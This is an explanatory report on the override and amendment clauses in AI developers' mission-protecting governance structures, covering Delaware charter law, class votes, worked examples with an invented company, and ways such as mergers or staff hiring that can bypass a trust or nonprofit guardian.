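# Amendment and override clauses in AI developers' mission-protecting governance structures

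## How a company's founding documents assign control

Some AI developers have given a trust or nonprofit special legal power over the company to protect its stated mission from the desire for profit. The best-known cases are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose a majority of the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. In this report, "guardian" means a trust, nonprofit or board with special legal rights meant to protect a company's mission.

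The documents that create a guardian also set out who may change or cancel its rights and by what vote. Some contain an override, a lawful way for others to change, cancel or defeat the guardian's rights without its consent. A guardian with wide powers may not keep them for long if the amendment clause does little to protect them. Understanding these clauses requires a little company law, mostly that of Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and most other large American companies are incorporated.

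### The chain of control

A Delaware company begins with a certificate of incorporation, or charter, a public document that creates the company's share classes and their rights. Its bylaws set internal rules, which may not contradict the charter.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. The directors manage the company together as a board, which also chooses the chief executive. Under the Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws require more.

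A majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive has to replace the board first, because shareholders cannot use the bylaws to give themselves the power to dismiss officers. John Gorman, who could vote a majority of the shares of Westech Capital, a Texas financial company, amended its bylaws in July 2014 to do this. He then purported to remove the chief executive and take the job himself. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery held the new bylaw invalid because choosing who runs the business is among a board's most important functions.

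That is usually easy. Holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove directors with or without cause. (If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause, unless the charter waives this.)

A company's charter can change who controls it. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a company may issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights. The charter may also let one class elect some of the directors, and under the Delaware Code only that class can then remove them without cause. Together, these rules make possible a guardian's basic tool, a share with almost no monetary value that elects most of the board. The other shareholders cannot remove the directors it elects without cause.

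### Changing the charter

The harder the charter is to change, the safer that share is. Section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, part of the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out the procedure for changing a charter.

Before shareholders can vote on an amendment, the board must adopt a resolution that sets it out and declares it advisable. Most amendments then need a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, which is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast. If a company has 100 votes and only 60 are cast, an amendment with 45 votes for and 15 against fails because it needs at least 51.

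Some amendments also need a class vote, a separate vote in which one class of shares can block the change. Section 242 gives a class this vote whenever an amendment would alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares for the worse, even if those shares otherwise have no vote and the charter doesn't provide for one. A guardian with its own class of shares therefore starts with a veto over amendments that would directly weaken that class's rights.

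The class veto protects the special rights that the charter gives to a class, including those that the statute writes into every charter by default, but not the rights that come with owning stock in general. The Delaware Supreme Court held this in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024). In 2022 the media company Fox and the social media company Snap had amended their charters to shield officers from damages claims for carelessness. Holders of non-voting shares argued that they should have had a class vote because they had lost the power to sue. The court disagreed, relying on a 1942 case, *Dickey Clay*, in which a company had enlarged a class of shares that ranked ahead of its common stock. The common shareholders were worse off, and most of their votes went against the plan, but they had no veto because their own shares kept the same rights.

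A class vote clearly protects a guardian's right to elect directors, but it may not protect the guardian's share of board seats. Suppose a charter lets the guardian elect "three directors" of a board of five, and the company adds four seats for others to fill. The guardian still elects three directors, but now out of nine. Under the reasoning of *Dickey Clay*, a court might treat this as a loss of relative position and not require a class vote. A right to elect "a majority of the directors" would be much safer.

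Drafters can also raise the number of votes an amendment needs. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter lets a charter require a supermajority, a set share of votes above one half, for any corporate action. If changes to the guardian's rights needed 85% of votes but an ordinary majority could delete that requirement, holders of 51% could delete it and then strip the guardian of its rights. Under Section 242, a charter clause that requires a greater vote than the statute does can be changed only by that same greater vote. This protection is automatic but covers only the charter. When part of a guardian's power rests on a separate contract, the parties must write equivalent protection into that contract themselves. Mergers and asset transfers raise further problems.

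An override must also avoid the statutory class vote, because the guardian could use that vote to block it. One apparent solution is to build the override into the special share from the start. The Delaware Code allows the terms of a charter to depend on outside events, including "a determination or action by any person or body". If a share's own terms end its rights once holders of 85% of the other votes decide to end them, its holder has arguably lost nothing that the charter promised.

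Delaware changed section 242 again on August 1, 2026, but the change does not affect any of this. It concerns the votes that listed companies need to alter the number of shares they may issue, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

### Three ways to protect a mission

The lightest form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A PBC has no guardian other than its ordinary board, which shareholders appoint and hold to account. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the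 public the company is meant to benefit. They meet their duties to shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form lets directors act on the company's mission but does little to make unwilling directors do so. Anthropic made the same point when it announced its trust, saying that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public or giving them a reason to consider its interests.

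A company can also give up PBC status more easily than it used to. Until 2020, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or reword its public benefit. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, approved on July 16 of that year, repealed the requirement. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), converting between an ordinary company and a PBC, in either direction, now takes only a majority of the outstanding shares. The current statute requires no special vote, so a company that wants a higher threshold has to put a supermajority clause in its charter.

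A company can place a guardian outside the board by giving special shares to a purpose trust. Unlike most trusts, which benefit particular people, a purpose trust pursues a stated aim, and its trustees must use their shares' power to elect directors to further that aim. The main account of how this works at an AI company is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who are not neutral because they advised Anthropic on the design. The company chose the first trustees. Serving trustees choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so the trustees regularly review one another.

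Such trustees answer legally to a purpose, which cannot go to court, so someone else must be able to enforce it. At Anthropic, according to Morley and colleagues, the company that the trust oversees can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough.

In this form, the charter gives the special shares their rights, and a separate contract, the Trust Agreement, governs the trustees. Changing either document can weaken the guardian, so Morley and colleagues stress that one set of amendment procedures covers both. Trust law gives the trust's purpose some protection. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows people to alter or eliminate that purpose only in the ways it specifies.

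The third form is a nonprofit parent, which controls a for-profit company through shares or other rights. In Delaware, such a nonprofit is usually a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders. Its charter or bylaws define its members, who elect the board by default. If those documents make the directors the only members, or let the directors fill vacancies, the board picks its own successors and investors cannot vote it out. If the nonprofit is a charity, a state attorney general oversees it.

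A nonprofit's board also has unusual freedom to change its own rules. By default, the Delaware Code lets a majority of the board amend the nonprofit's charter without anyone else's approval, although the charter can require the members' approval. The nonprofit's rights in the for-profit company depend on the company's charter, which can protect them with a class vote, as it can a trust's. But a class vote only blocks changes that the holder of the rights opposes, so a trust or nonprofit can still vote to give up its rights, either because it wants to or because it is under enough pressure.

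### A small example

Alder PBC, an invented company, has five directors. Holders of its ordinary shares have 100 votes between them and elect two of the directors. A trust owns the one special share, which elects the other three and carries no other vote.

If all five directors attend a meeting, three votes can dismiss the chief executive. The trust's three directors can therefore do it alone, even if every ordinary shareholder objects. The ordinary shareholders cannot do it even if they are unanimous, because their two directors would be outvoted and they cannot remove the other three without cause. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either, so it has to persuade its directors or replace them with people who will act. Three directors make a quorum, so if only one of the trust's directors comes to a properly called meeting, the ordinary shareholders' two directors can outvote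 that one.

If the ordinary shareholders wanted to abolish the special share and there were no statutory class vote, they would need the board to propose the amendment and 51 of the 100 ordinary votes to pass it. The trust could stop them only if all three of its directors refused to propose the amendment.

With the class vote restored, the trust can block the amendment. It holds the only share in its class, so its no vote defeats the amendment even if all 100 ordinary votes favor it.

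Finally, suppose Alder's founders wrote an override into the special share's terms at the start, so that the share loses its rights if holders of 85 ordinary votes decide it should. The trust can then no longer prevent this by refusing consent. Depending on the clause's wording, the board may not need to propose the change, in which case the trust's three directors cannot prevent it either.

| Rule for abolishing the special share | Ordinary votes needed | Is the trust's consent needed? | Fewest ordinary votes that can block it |
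|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority, no class vote | 51 | No | 50 |
| Ordinary majority plus class vote | 51 | Yes | 50 |
| Override at 85% | 85 | No | 16 |

Shareholders with 16 votes between them can block the override and preserve the trust. Founders who own 20 votes can therefore protect it on their own. But if they turn against the trust, the other shareholders may be too few or too scattered to block the override.

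The special share also gives Alder's mission limited protection. An amendment dropping the company's PBC status would not change the trust's right to elect three directors, so under the reasoning of the Fox and Snap case, the trust would probably have no class vote on it. Unless the charter gave the trust a say, the trust would have to rely on its directors to refuse to propose the change.

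## Arguments for and against an override

Founders who protect a company's mission usually expect that they or their successors will one day want to abandon it for money. Giving a guardian rights that shareholders cannot cancel makes the mission more believable to employees, customers and governments. Economists call this commitment, which means giving up a later choice so that others will trust a promise today. But then nobody can correct a guardian who turns out badly. An override restores some freedom to correct mistakes but makes the promise easier to break.

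Governments face a similar problem with inflation. A government that sets interest rates itself may cut them before an election, so many leave the job to an independent central bank. Some keep a reserve power to overrule the bank. The British Treasury, for example, can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances. If overruling the bank would hurt a government politically, the government will do it only in an emergency. A bank that knows this can follow its own policy in ordinary times and yield to the government in an emergency.

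That is a good result if a rigid inflation target does the most harm in emergencies. For an AI company, the extreme case might be a model that is both very dangerous and very profitable, which would give shareholders the strongest incentive to judge badly.

### The case for an override

Guardians can be wrong, and the usual ways of disciplining people who run companies don't work on them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls them "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may not only do too little, as most critics conclude, but also do too much, hurting both investors and their own mission. They favor an override, which they call a "kill switch", to limit that damage.

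Their evidence is thin, because they count only three companies whose guardians can overrule investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge the first two to be failures. Two cases show that giving guardians this power can backfire, but not how often it does. Fried was also an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper discusses.

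Another argument for an override is that nobody elects guardians. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The risk grows as trustees choose successors whom the founders may never have met. An override gives shareholders a remedy even if nobody foresaw the problem. It doesn't make the guardian answer to the public, though, because most of the people an AI company's mission is supposed to protect own none of its shares.

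Guardians can also become captured or idle. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But an investor override is a poor remedy, because investors have little reason to remove a guardian who puts profit ahead of the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes the same point about lawsuits, arguing that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably not lax ones who permit unsafe and profitable strategies. The risk that a guardian will be idle is therefore a reason to let someone other than investors replace it.

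The last argument for an override is that investors may refuse to fund a company whose guardian they can never correct, leaving it unable to afford its mission. Fried and Reiter expect future companies that install guardians to include an override for investors. Yet Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company and investors had no override. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors may have thought the possible returns justified the risk, or expected their leverage to protect them. An override may make money cheaper or easier to raise, but investors don't always require one.

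### The case against an override

A company's promise needs little protection until keeping it becomes expensive. Sharma's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the trust by pointing to "key junctures" at which the company's decisions will have consequences far beyond it. If holding back a model at such a moment costs billions, shareholders will also have their strongest reason to use an override.

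People who can cancel an AI developer's promise to protect its mission often gain by doing so. Suppose a guardian of that mission blocks a product that would earn shareholders $20 billion and do $100 billion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders who care only about their returns would vote to remove the guardian, although releasing the product would cost society as a whole $80 billion. If these shareholders have the power to remove the guardian, they will keep it only while its decisions cost them little.

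Many shareholders care about more than money, but the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why this may not be enough to preserve a company's social aims. A bidder might offer to buy a company at a high price and run it in a more profitable and more harmful way. A shareholder with a conscience weighs the price against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that she feels responsible for it. She might be willing to give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she may value her part in preventing it at only $5, and sell for a gain of $1,000. If other shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins. Boards that fear such bids put profit first to avoid them. Hart and Zingales call this loss of social aims "amoral drift", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies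 their theory to AI companies.

The argument applies less well to an override vote. A shareholder who sells to the bidder receives the premium for selling, whereas a successful override raises the value of everyone's shares, including those of people who voted against it. A small shareholder can therefore vote her conscience at almost no cost. The drift is more likely to happen before the vote, as shareholders who care about the mission sell to buyers who care only about returns. Fund managers may also feel bound to put returns first when they vote, because they are investing other people's savings.

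Giving employees a say may not solve the problem. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. These groups have unusual leverage over AI companies, which depend heavily on scarce researchers and on computing power from large technology companies. If they hold shares, they also have much the same financial interest as investors.

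Fried and Reiter are less worried because they expect investors to leave the guardian alone when humanity is really at risk. Many investors would share the guardian's concern, they argue, and others would fear public criticism or government intervention. They think investors are most likely to use an override when a guardian seems unreasonable and few outsiders would object to its removal. Their prediction depends on investors being able to recognize the danger. But experts might well disagree about whether a model was dangerous, and investors would have a financial reason to believe the more reassuring ones.

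An override can also influence guardians without a vote, so an override that shareholders have never used may still have had an effect. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of removal to deter guardians from acting unreasonably, but the same threat could make a good guardian too cautious to block a profitable release.

### Weighing two errors

An override lets a company replace a bad guardian, but it also risks the loss of a good one. Ordinary companies face a similar choice with their managers. *Principal Costs*, by Goshen and Squire, describes how investors who can easily replace managers sometimes mistakenly target effective ones, while investors who cannot replace them have to put up with bad ones. Since no arrangement avoids both problems, Goshen and Squire argue that the best balance differs from company to company. Their theory concerns the value of a business, but the mistakes of an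 AI company's guardian could also hurt people who have no stake in the company.

For a dispute serious enough to cause an override vote, the expected loss is:

(chance the guardian is right × chance it is removed if right × cost of removing a good guardian) + (chance it is wrong × chance it survives if wrong × cost of keeping a bad guardian)

A higher threshold makes a guardian's removal less likely, whether the guardian is right or wrong. It helps only if the benefit of protecting good guardians outweighs the harm of keeping bad ones in place.

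Alder PBC, the invented company from the previous section, has 100 ordinary votes. Suppose its founders hold 20 and other investors hold 80. Suppose also that the trust is right in 60% of serious disputes and that either error causes a loss of 100 units. At a 75% threshold, the investors can remove the trust without the founders if they cast 75 of their 80 votes for removal. At 85%, they need at least five of the founders' votes.

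In the first case, the founders always judge the dispute correctly. If the trust is right, they support it, and the investors have a 30% chance of removing it at the 75% threshold and no chance at 85%. If the trust is wrong, the founders vote against it. The investors then need only 55 votes of their own at the 75% threshold, where their chance is 95%, and 65 at the 85% threshold, where it is 90%.

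In the second case, the founders chose the trustees and support them whatever they do. At the 75% threshold, the investors again have a 30% chance of removing the trust if it is right. If it is wrong, the chance rises to 70% because more investors want it gone. At the 85% threshold, they can never remove it.

| Founders' behavior | Threshold | Chance of removal if the trust is right | Chance of removal if it is wrong | Expected loss |
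|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge correctly | 75% | 30% | 95% | 20 |
| Judge correctly | 85% | 0% | 90% | 4 |
| Always support the trust | 75% | 30% | 70% | 30 |
| Always support the trust | 85% | 0% | 0% | 40 |

Raising the threshold cuts the expected loss from 20 to 4 in the first case and increases it from 30 to 40 in the second. The higher threshold gives the founders a veto, so whether it helps depends on how they use that veto.

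The second result also depends on the other invented numbers. Even with founders who always support the trust, the 85% threshold would be better if removing a good trust did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as keeping a bad one, or if the trust were right in more than 70% of disputes.

People who fear irreversible harm from AI will consider the loss of a good guardian very serious. Fried and Reiter give a reason to consider it less serious: if only one or two companies have guardians, competitors without them will rush to take up the profitable opportunities those companies abandon. This argument is more convincing when competitors can soon copy a product than when a company is well ahead of the others.

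### How design changes the balance

How hard a percentage threshold is to reach depends on which shares count. Charter amendments usually need approval from a set percentage of all outstanding stock, but according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts, a vote can also be measured against only the shares present or represented at a meeting. At 60% turnout, a 75% threshold can be met only under the second method.

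*Frozen Charters*, by Hirst, describes a charter amendment at the oil refiner Phillips 66 that had the board's support and more than 98% of the votes cast, but failed because it needed 80% of all outstanding shares. The owners of 16% of the shares had not told their brokers how to vote, and since 2012 New York Stock Exchange policy had barred brokers from voting such shares on charter amendments. If the threshold had been 85%, the amendment would have failed even if all the other shareholders had voted for it. Hirst estimates that the 2012 change left 13% to 15% of US companies unable to amend part of their charters.

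An override that a few large investors could use at a private company may become unusable when thousands of people own the shares. Min (2021) notes in *Shareholder Voice in Corporate Charter Amendments* that scattered shareholders often have little reason to study a proposal and find it hard to act together. This makes both good and bad guardians harder to override. If directors must also propose an override, as they must propose a charter amendment, directors chosen by the guardian can refuse to do so.

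A large majority is also better evidence of a guardian's failure if the voters have different interests. Ten investors who stand to profit from the same product may all vote to remove the guardian that blocked it, but their agreement is weak evidence that the guardian was wrong. A charter could require separate approval from shareholders with less to gain, or count only shares held for several years, to stop anyone from buying shares just to remove the guardian. It could also cap each shareholder's votes, although a large shareholder might get around this by splitting its shares among several companies.

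There is less agreement about how a threshold should change over time. Morley and colleagues, who call Anthropic's override a "failsafe", explain that its threshold rises as experience accumulates and as more powerful technology makes commitment more necessary. Research on dual-class shares, which typically give founders extra votes, offers a reason to loosen control instead. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that the benefits of a founder's control tend to shrink after a company lists its shares, while the costs tend to grow. They favor ending the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder extend them. *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) replies that a founder's vision has no fixed lifespan, so a fixed expiry date could remove a good controller.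 Steve Jobs, for example, created the iPhone long after Apple listed its shares.

As an AI company's models become more powerful, a good guardian becomes more valuable. But doubts about the guardian may also grow, because after several rounds of successors, the founders' original choice of trustees is a weaker guide to who is in charge. A rising override threshold makes sense if the value of a good guardian grows faster than these doubts. In a 2025 post on Columbia Law School's blog, Passador discussed clauses that phase out long-term shareholders' extra votes either over time or after certain events. By analogy, an AI company could raise its threshold when its models reached a certain level of capability, rather than on set dates.

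A delay before an override takes effect gives trustees time to explain themselves and shareholders time to calm down after a bad quarter. Requiring two votes six months apart would be a stronger safeguard against a hasty override, because shareholders would have to stay angry until the second vote. But bad trustees would keep their powers in the meantime, and six months could be long enough to ruin a company that depends on raising money quickly.

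Publicity helps protect a good guardian from removal, because fear of criticism can restrain investors only if other people will learn what they did. Outsiders also need to know the terms of an override to judge how much a guardian's protection is worth. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on unclear terms. Publicity is less useful when a guardian acts on security information that it cannot reveal, because only the investors can then give their side of the story.

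Finally, a charter can require the consent of a regulator or another outsider who doesn't share the investors' financial interest before an override takes effect. This protects a good guardian only if the outsider is competent and willing to resist pressure. Fried and Reiter doubt that the state attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit will always have the will, resources or political influence to protect its mission. The charter should also specify what happens if the outsider doesn't respond. An overworked regulator adds no protection if silence counts as consent, but treating silence as refusal may leave shareholders unable to remove even a guardian whom nobody wants to keep.

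## Legal routes round a protected right

An override removes a guardian openly, on terms that everyone could read in advance. A company can sometimes get the same result without changing the clause that protects the guardian. It can merge, move its business into another company, reincorporate in another state, issue new shares or rewrite a contract outside the charter. A buyer can also hire the staff and license the technology, which leaves the guardian with full legal control of a company that has little business left.

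### Mergers

In a merger, two companies become one, and only one of their charters survives. The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires each company's board to adopt a resolution approving a merger agreement. The agreement sets out what each old share becomes, which may be a share in the surviving company, a share in another company, or cash. Holders of a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote must then normally approve the agreement. The merger provisions contain no equivalent of Section 242's class veto over harmful amendments.

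Chris-Craft Industries ran into this gap in 1989. BHC, a company it controlled, held all the Series B preferred shares in Warner Communications. The publisher Time had bought about half of Warner's common shares and planned to complete the takeover by merging a subsidiary into Warner, which would force BHC to exchange its Warner shares for preferred shares in Time. Warner's charter required the consent of two-thirds of the Series B shares before the company could "amend, alter or repeal any of the provisions" of the charter to their detriment. For the purposes of the case, Warner and Time accepted that the exchange would hurt BHC.

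In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery still held that BHC had no class vote. The harm came from the conversion of the shares, which took place under the merger provisions, and the court regarded the accompanying charter amendment as housekeeping. It also noted that another clause gave the Series B shares a vote on certain mergers, so the drafters had known how to provide for one. The ruling rests on the doctrine of independent legal significance, under which a company that follows the rules for one kind of transaction need not also follow the rules for a different kind that would have had the same effect.

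Nine years later, a few extra words in a charter led to the opposite result. Avatex, a company in poor financial health, created a subsidiary, Xetava, on April 13, 1998, and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava. Avatex's preferred shareholders would receive about 73% of Xetava's common shares and lose their special rights. Avatex's charter required the consent of two-thirds of one series of the preferred shares for any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" of the charter's provisions.

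The Court of Chancery followed *Warner* and ruled for Avatex, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998). The court counted this as a repeal because the merger would make Avatex's charter a legal nullity. Avatex argued that the clause covered only mergers that Avatex survived with an amended charter. That reading would have made the word "consolidation" meaningless, because in a consolidation all the old companies disappear into a new one.

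The Delaware Supreme Court then distinguished three kinds of clause for future drafters. A clause that covers only amendment, alteration or repeal gives the class no vote on a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives the class a vote when a merger harms it by changing or removing its protections. A broader clause can require the class's approval for any merger.

Courts have held later drafters to this guidance. Juniper Financial, a credit card company, needed $50 million in 2002, and the only willing investor was CIBC, a Canadian bank that already controlled it. The venture capital firm Benchmark held junior preferred shares. Juniper first considered amending its charter, but realized that the junior holders might be able to block this. It decided instead to merge with its own subsidiary, which would leave Juniper in existence with a new charter. The deal as a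 whole would cut the junior holders' stake from about 29% to 7%, and their priority claim if the company closed from about $115 million to $15 million.

Juniper's charter gave the junior holders a vote on actions that would "materially adversely change" their rights, and on the creation of any shares ranking above theirs. In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV v. Vague* (2002), the Court of Chancery refused to stop the merger because neither clause mentioned mergers. Juniper had adopted the charter after *Avatex*, so its drafters should have known to mention them. The ruling was preliminary, and the court also gave weight to the need for money at Juniper, which expected to fall below its regulators' capital standard within about two weeks.

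Two earlier cases that the Delaware Court of Chancery discussed in *Benchmark* narrow the protection further. In one, the charter covered changes "by amendment" of the charter "or otherwise", and the court held that "or otherwise" did not include mergers. In the other, the court read a supermajority requirement as applying only to charter amendments. Requiring 85% of the votes for an override therefore gives an AI company's guardian little protection if holders of 51% can get the same result through a merger.

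Delaware courts require a charter to state special rights clearly, so a guardian should not count on sympathy for its public mission. A court might still feel more sympathy for a trust with such a mission than for the investors in these disputes, who were all fighting over money. The guardian might also argue that the directors breached their duties, a question that neither *Avatex* nor *Benchmark* decided, but it would then have to prove misconduct rather than rely on the clause alone.

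### How a merger could remove Alder's trust

Suppose Alder PBC, the invented company from earlier sections, has no override. Its charter forbids the company to "amend, alter or repeal" any provision in a way that harms the special share unless the trust consents. As before, the trust elects three of the five directors.

The trust opposes a profitable product. The investors persuade one of the trust's three directors that the trust is being unreasonable, which gives them a 3–2 majority on the board. The board creates a shell company, Birch PBC, whose charter has no special share and lets ordinary shareholders elect all five directors. It then approves an agreement to merge Alder into Birch. Each Alder share, including the special share, will become an ordinary Birch share.

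The agreement now needs 51 of the 100 ordinary votes and gets 60. The trust cannot vote on it because its share carries a vote only in the election of directors. When the merger takes effect, Birch acquires Alder's models, contracts and other assets, and Alder's charter ceases to exist. Birch changes its name to Alder. The trust now has one vote out of 101, although nobody has amended the clause that protected it.

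The investors could not have passed a charter amendment just by winning over one director, because the trust could still have refused its consent. The merger did not need that consent, so the trust could rely only on its directors' loyalty to stop it. It could have replaced the director who changed sides, but only if it had learned of the plan before the merger agreement bound the company.

The words in Avatex's charter would have stopped this merger. They might not stop a version in which the trust receives cash, because the preferred shareholders in *Avatex* accepted that they would have no vote if a merger cashed them out. Cash is little use to a trust whose share was worth almost nothing except for its votes. Alder's charter therefore needs something broader, such as:

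> The corporation shall not do any of the following, directly or through any subsidiary, and whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer of assets or otherwise, without the prior written consent of the holder of the special share and the holder's approval in a separate class vote:
>
> (a) end, reduce or avoid any right of the special share;
>
> (b) take part in any merger, consolidation or conversion, unless the holder keeps the same rights in the surviving company and in any company that controls it; or
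>
> (c) transfer or exclusively license all or substantially all of its assets, unless the recipient first grants the holder the same rights.

The reference to "any company that controls it" stops investors from putting a new parent above the company and leaving the trust to supervise a subsidiary. The clause requires both consent and a class vote because the two can differ in law. According to Delaware Litigation's *Merger upheld in light of shareholders right to consent but not vote* (2007), the Court of Chancery drew that distinction in *Matulich v. Aegis* and upheld the merger. If Alder's founders also wanted an override, they would have to exempt it from this clause and require the same 85% vote whichever route the shareholders took.

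### Assets, states, shares and contracts

A company can also escape its guardian's control by transferring its business to another entity. A Delaware company needs approval from its board and from holders of a majority of its outstanding voting shares to sell all or substantially all of its assets, but the statute gives no class of shares a separate veto. A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no shareholder vote unless the charter requires one. Alder could therefore move its models into a subsidiary controlled by Alder's board. If the subsidiary later sold 60% of its voting shares to investors, the trust would still elect most of Alder's directors, but Alder would no longer control the models.

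Moving to another state can have a similar effect. A Delaware company can convert into a company governed by another state's law if its board and a majority of its outstanding voting shares approve. The new state's law then determines which changes need a class vote. Under the reasoning in *Warner*, a clause that covers only amendments probably doesn't cover a conversion.

Issuing new shares is a slower route. It can change who is able to use or block an override, though it doesn't take away a special share's right to elect most of the board. Alder's founders, with 20 of the 100 ordinary votes, can block an override that requires 85%. If Alder sells investors new shares carrying 34 votes, an override needs 114 of 134 votes. The other shareholders now have exactly 114, so the founders lose their veto even though they haven't sold any shares. The board can issue the new shares on its own if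 the charter already authorizes enough of them. This can happen without anyone intending to harm the trust, because an AI company that keeps raising money for computing power will dilute its founders.

Exceptions in a charter can weaken its limits on new shares. In *Benchmark*, the court agreed that Juniper's charter required the junior holders' approval before the company issued higher-ranking shares. But the charter also let CIBC waive that requirement in many circumstances, and the court thought CIBC could probably do so in this case. The court relied partly on *Dickey Clay*, the 1942 case on higher-ranking shares.

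A contract outside the charter can also weaken a guardian, even if its share keeps every right. If a separate agreement governs how a trust chooses its trustees, changing that agreement so that the company's board chooses them would give control of the guardian's votes to the people it is meant to watch, and the charter's class vote would not prevent the change. A guardian may also have given up its rights in a shareholders' agreement. Shareholders in the company Authentix had agreed not to ask a court to value their shares after a merger, and in 2021 the Delaware courts enforced that promise, although the common shareholders had received little or nothing. An agreement to support any sale that the board approves could likewise take away a guardian's veto. A guardian can also accept an entirely new set of documents, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in the company's 2025 restructuring.

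### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

All the routes described so far need a board decision, and most also need a shareholder vote, but an AI company's staff, its most valuable asset, can leave without either.

Axios' *Artificial intelligence's $100 billion possibility* (2023) noted that Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, was a PBC. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its 70 employees. Four months earlier, Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff during the dispute over that company's chief executive.

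Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. About $620 million was for a license to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept its technology and could license it to others. Investors in an early $225 million round got back 1.5 times their money, and those in the $1.3 billion round got back 1.1 times, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*.

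Inflection kept its legal form. A year later its new chief executive, Sean White, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that "there was no acquisition" and that Inflection was still a public benefit corporation. But the company had stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to selling AI to businesses.

In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that the deal counted as a merger under UK law because Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without other assets. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor, and did not consider a guardian's mission in reaching that decision.

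Inflection's founders led the move, so the deal doesn't show what would have happened if a guardian had resisted. A guardian that controlled the board could have refused to license the models or to give up the right to sue, but it could not have made the staff stay. The CMA observed that AI technology can quickly become obsolete without further development, so a company that kept its models but lost its researchers would see those models lose value. Refusing would also have meant turning down the money that repaid investors. Once most of the staff are ready to leave, even a guardian with an absolute veto may find agreeing the least bad choice.

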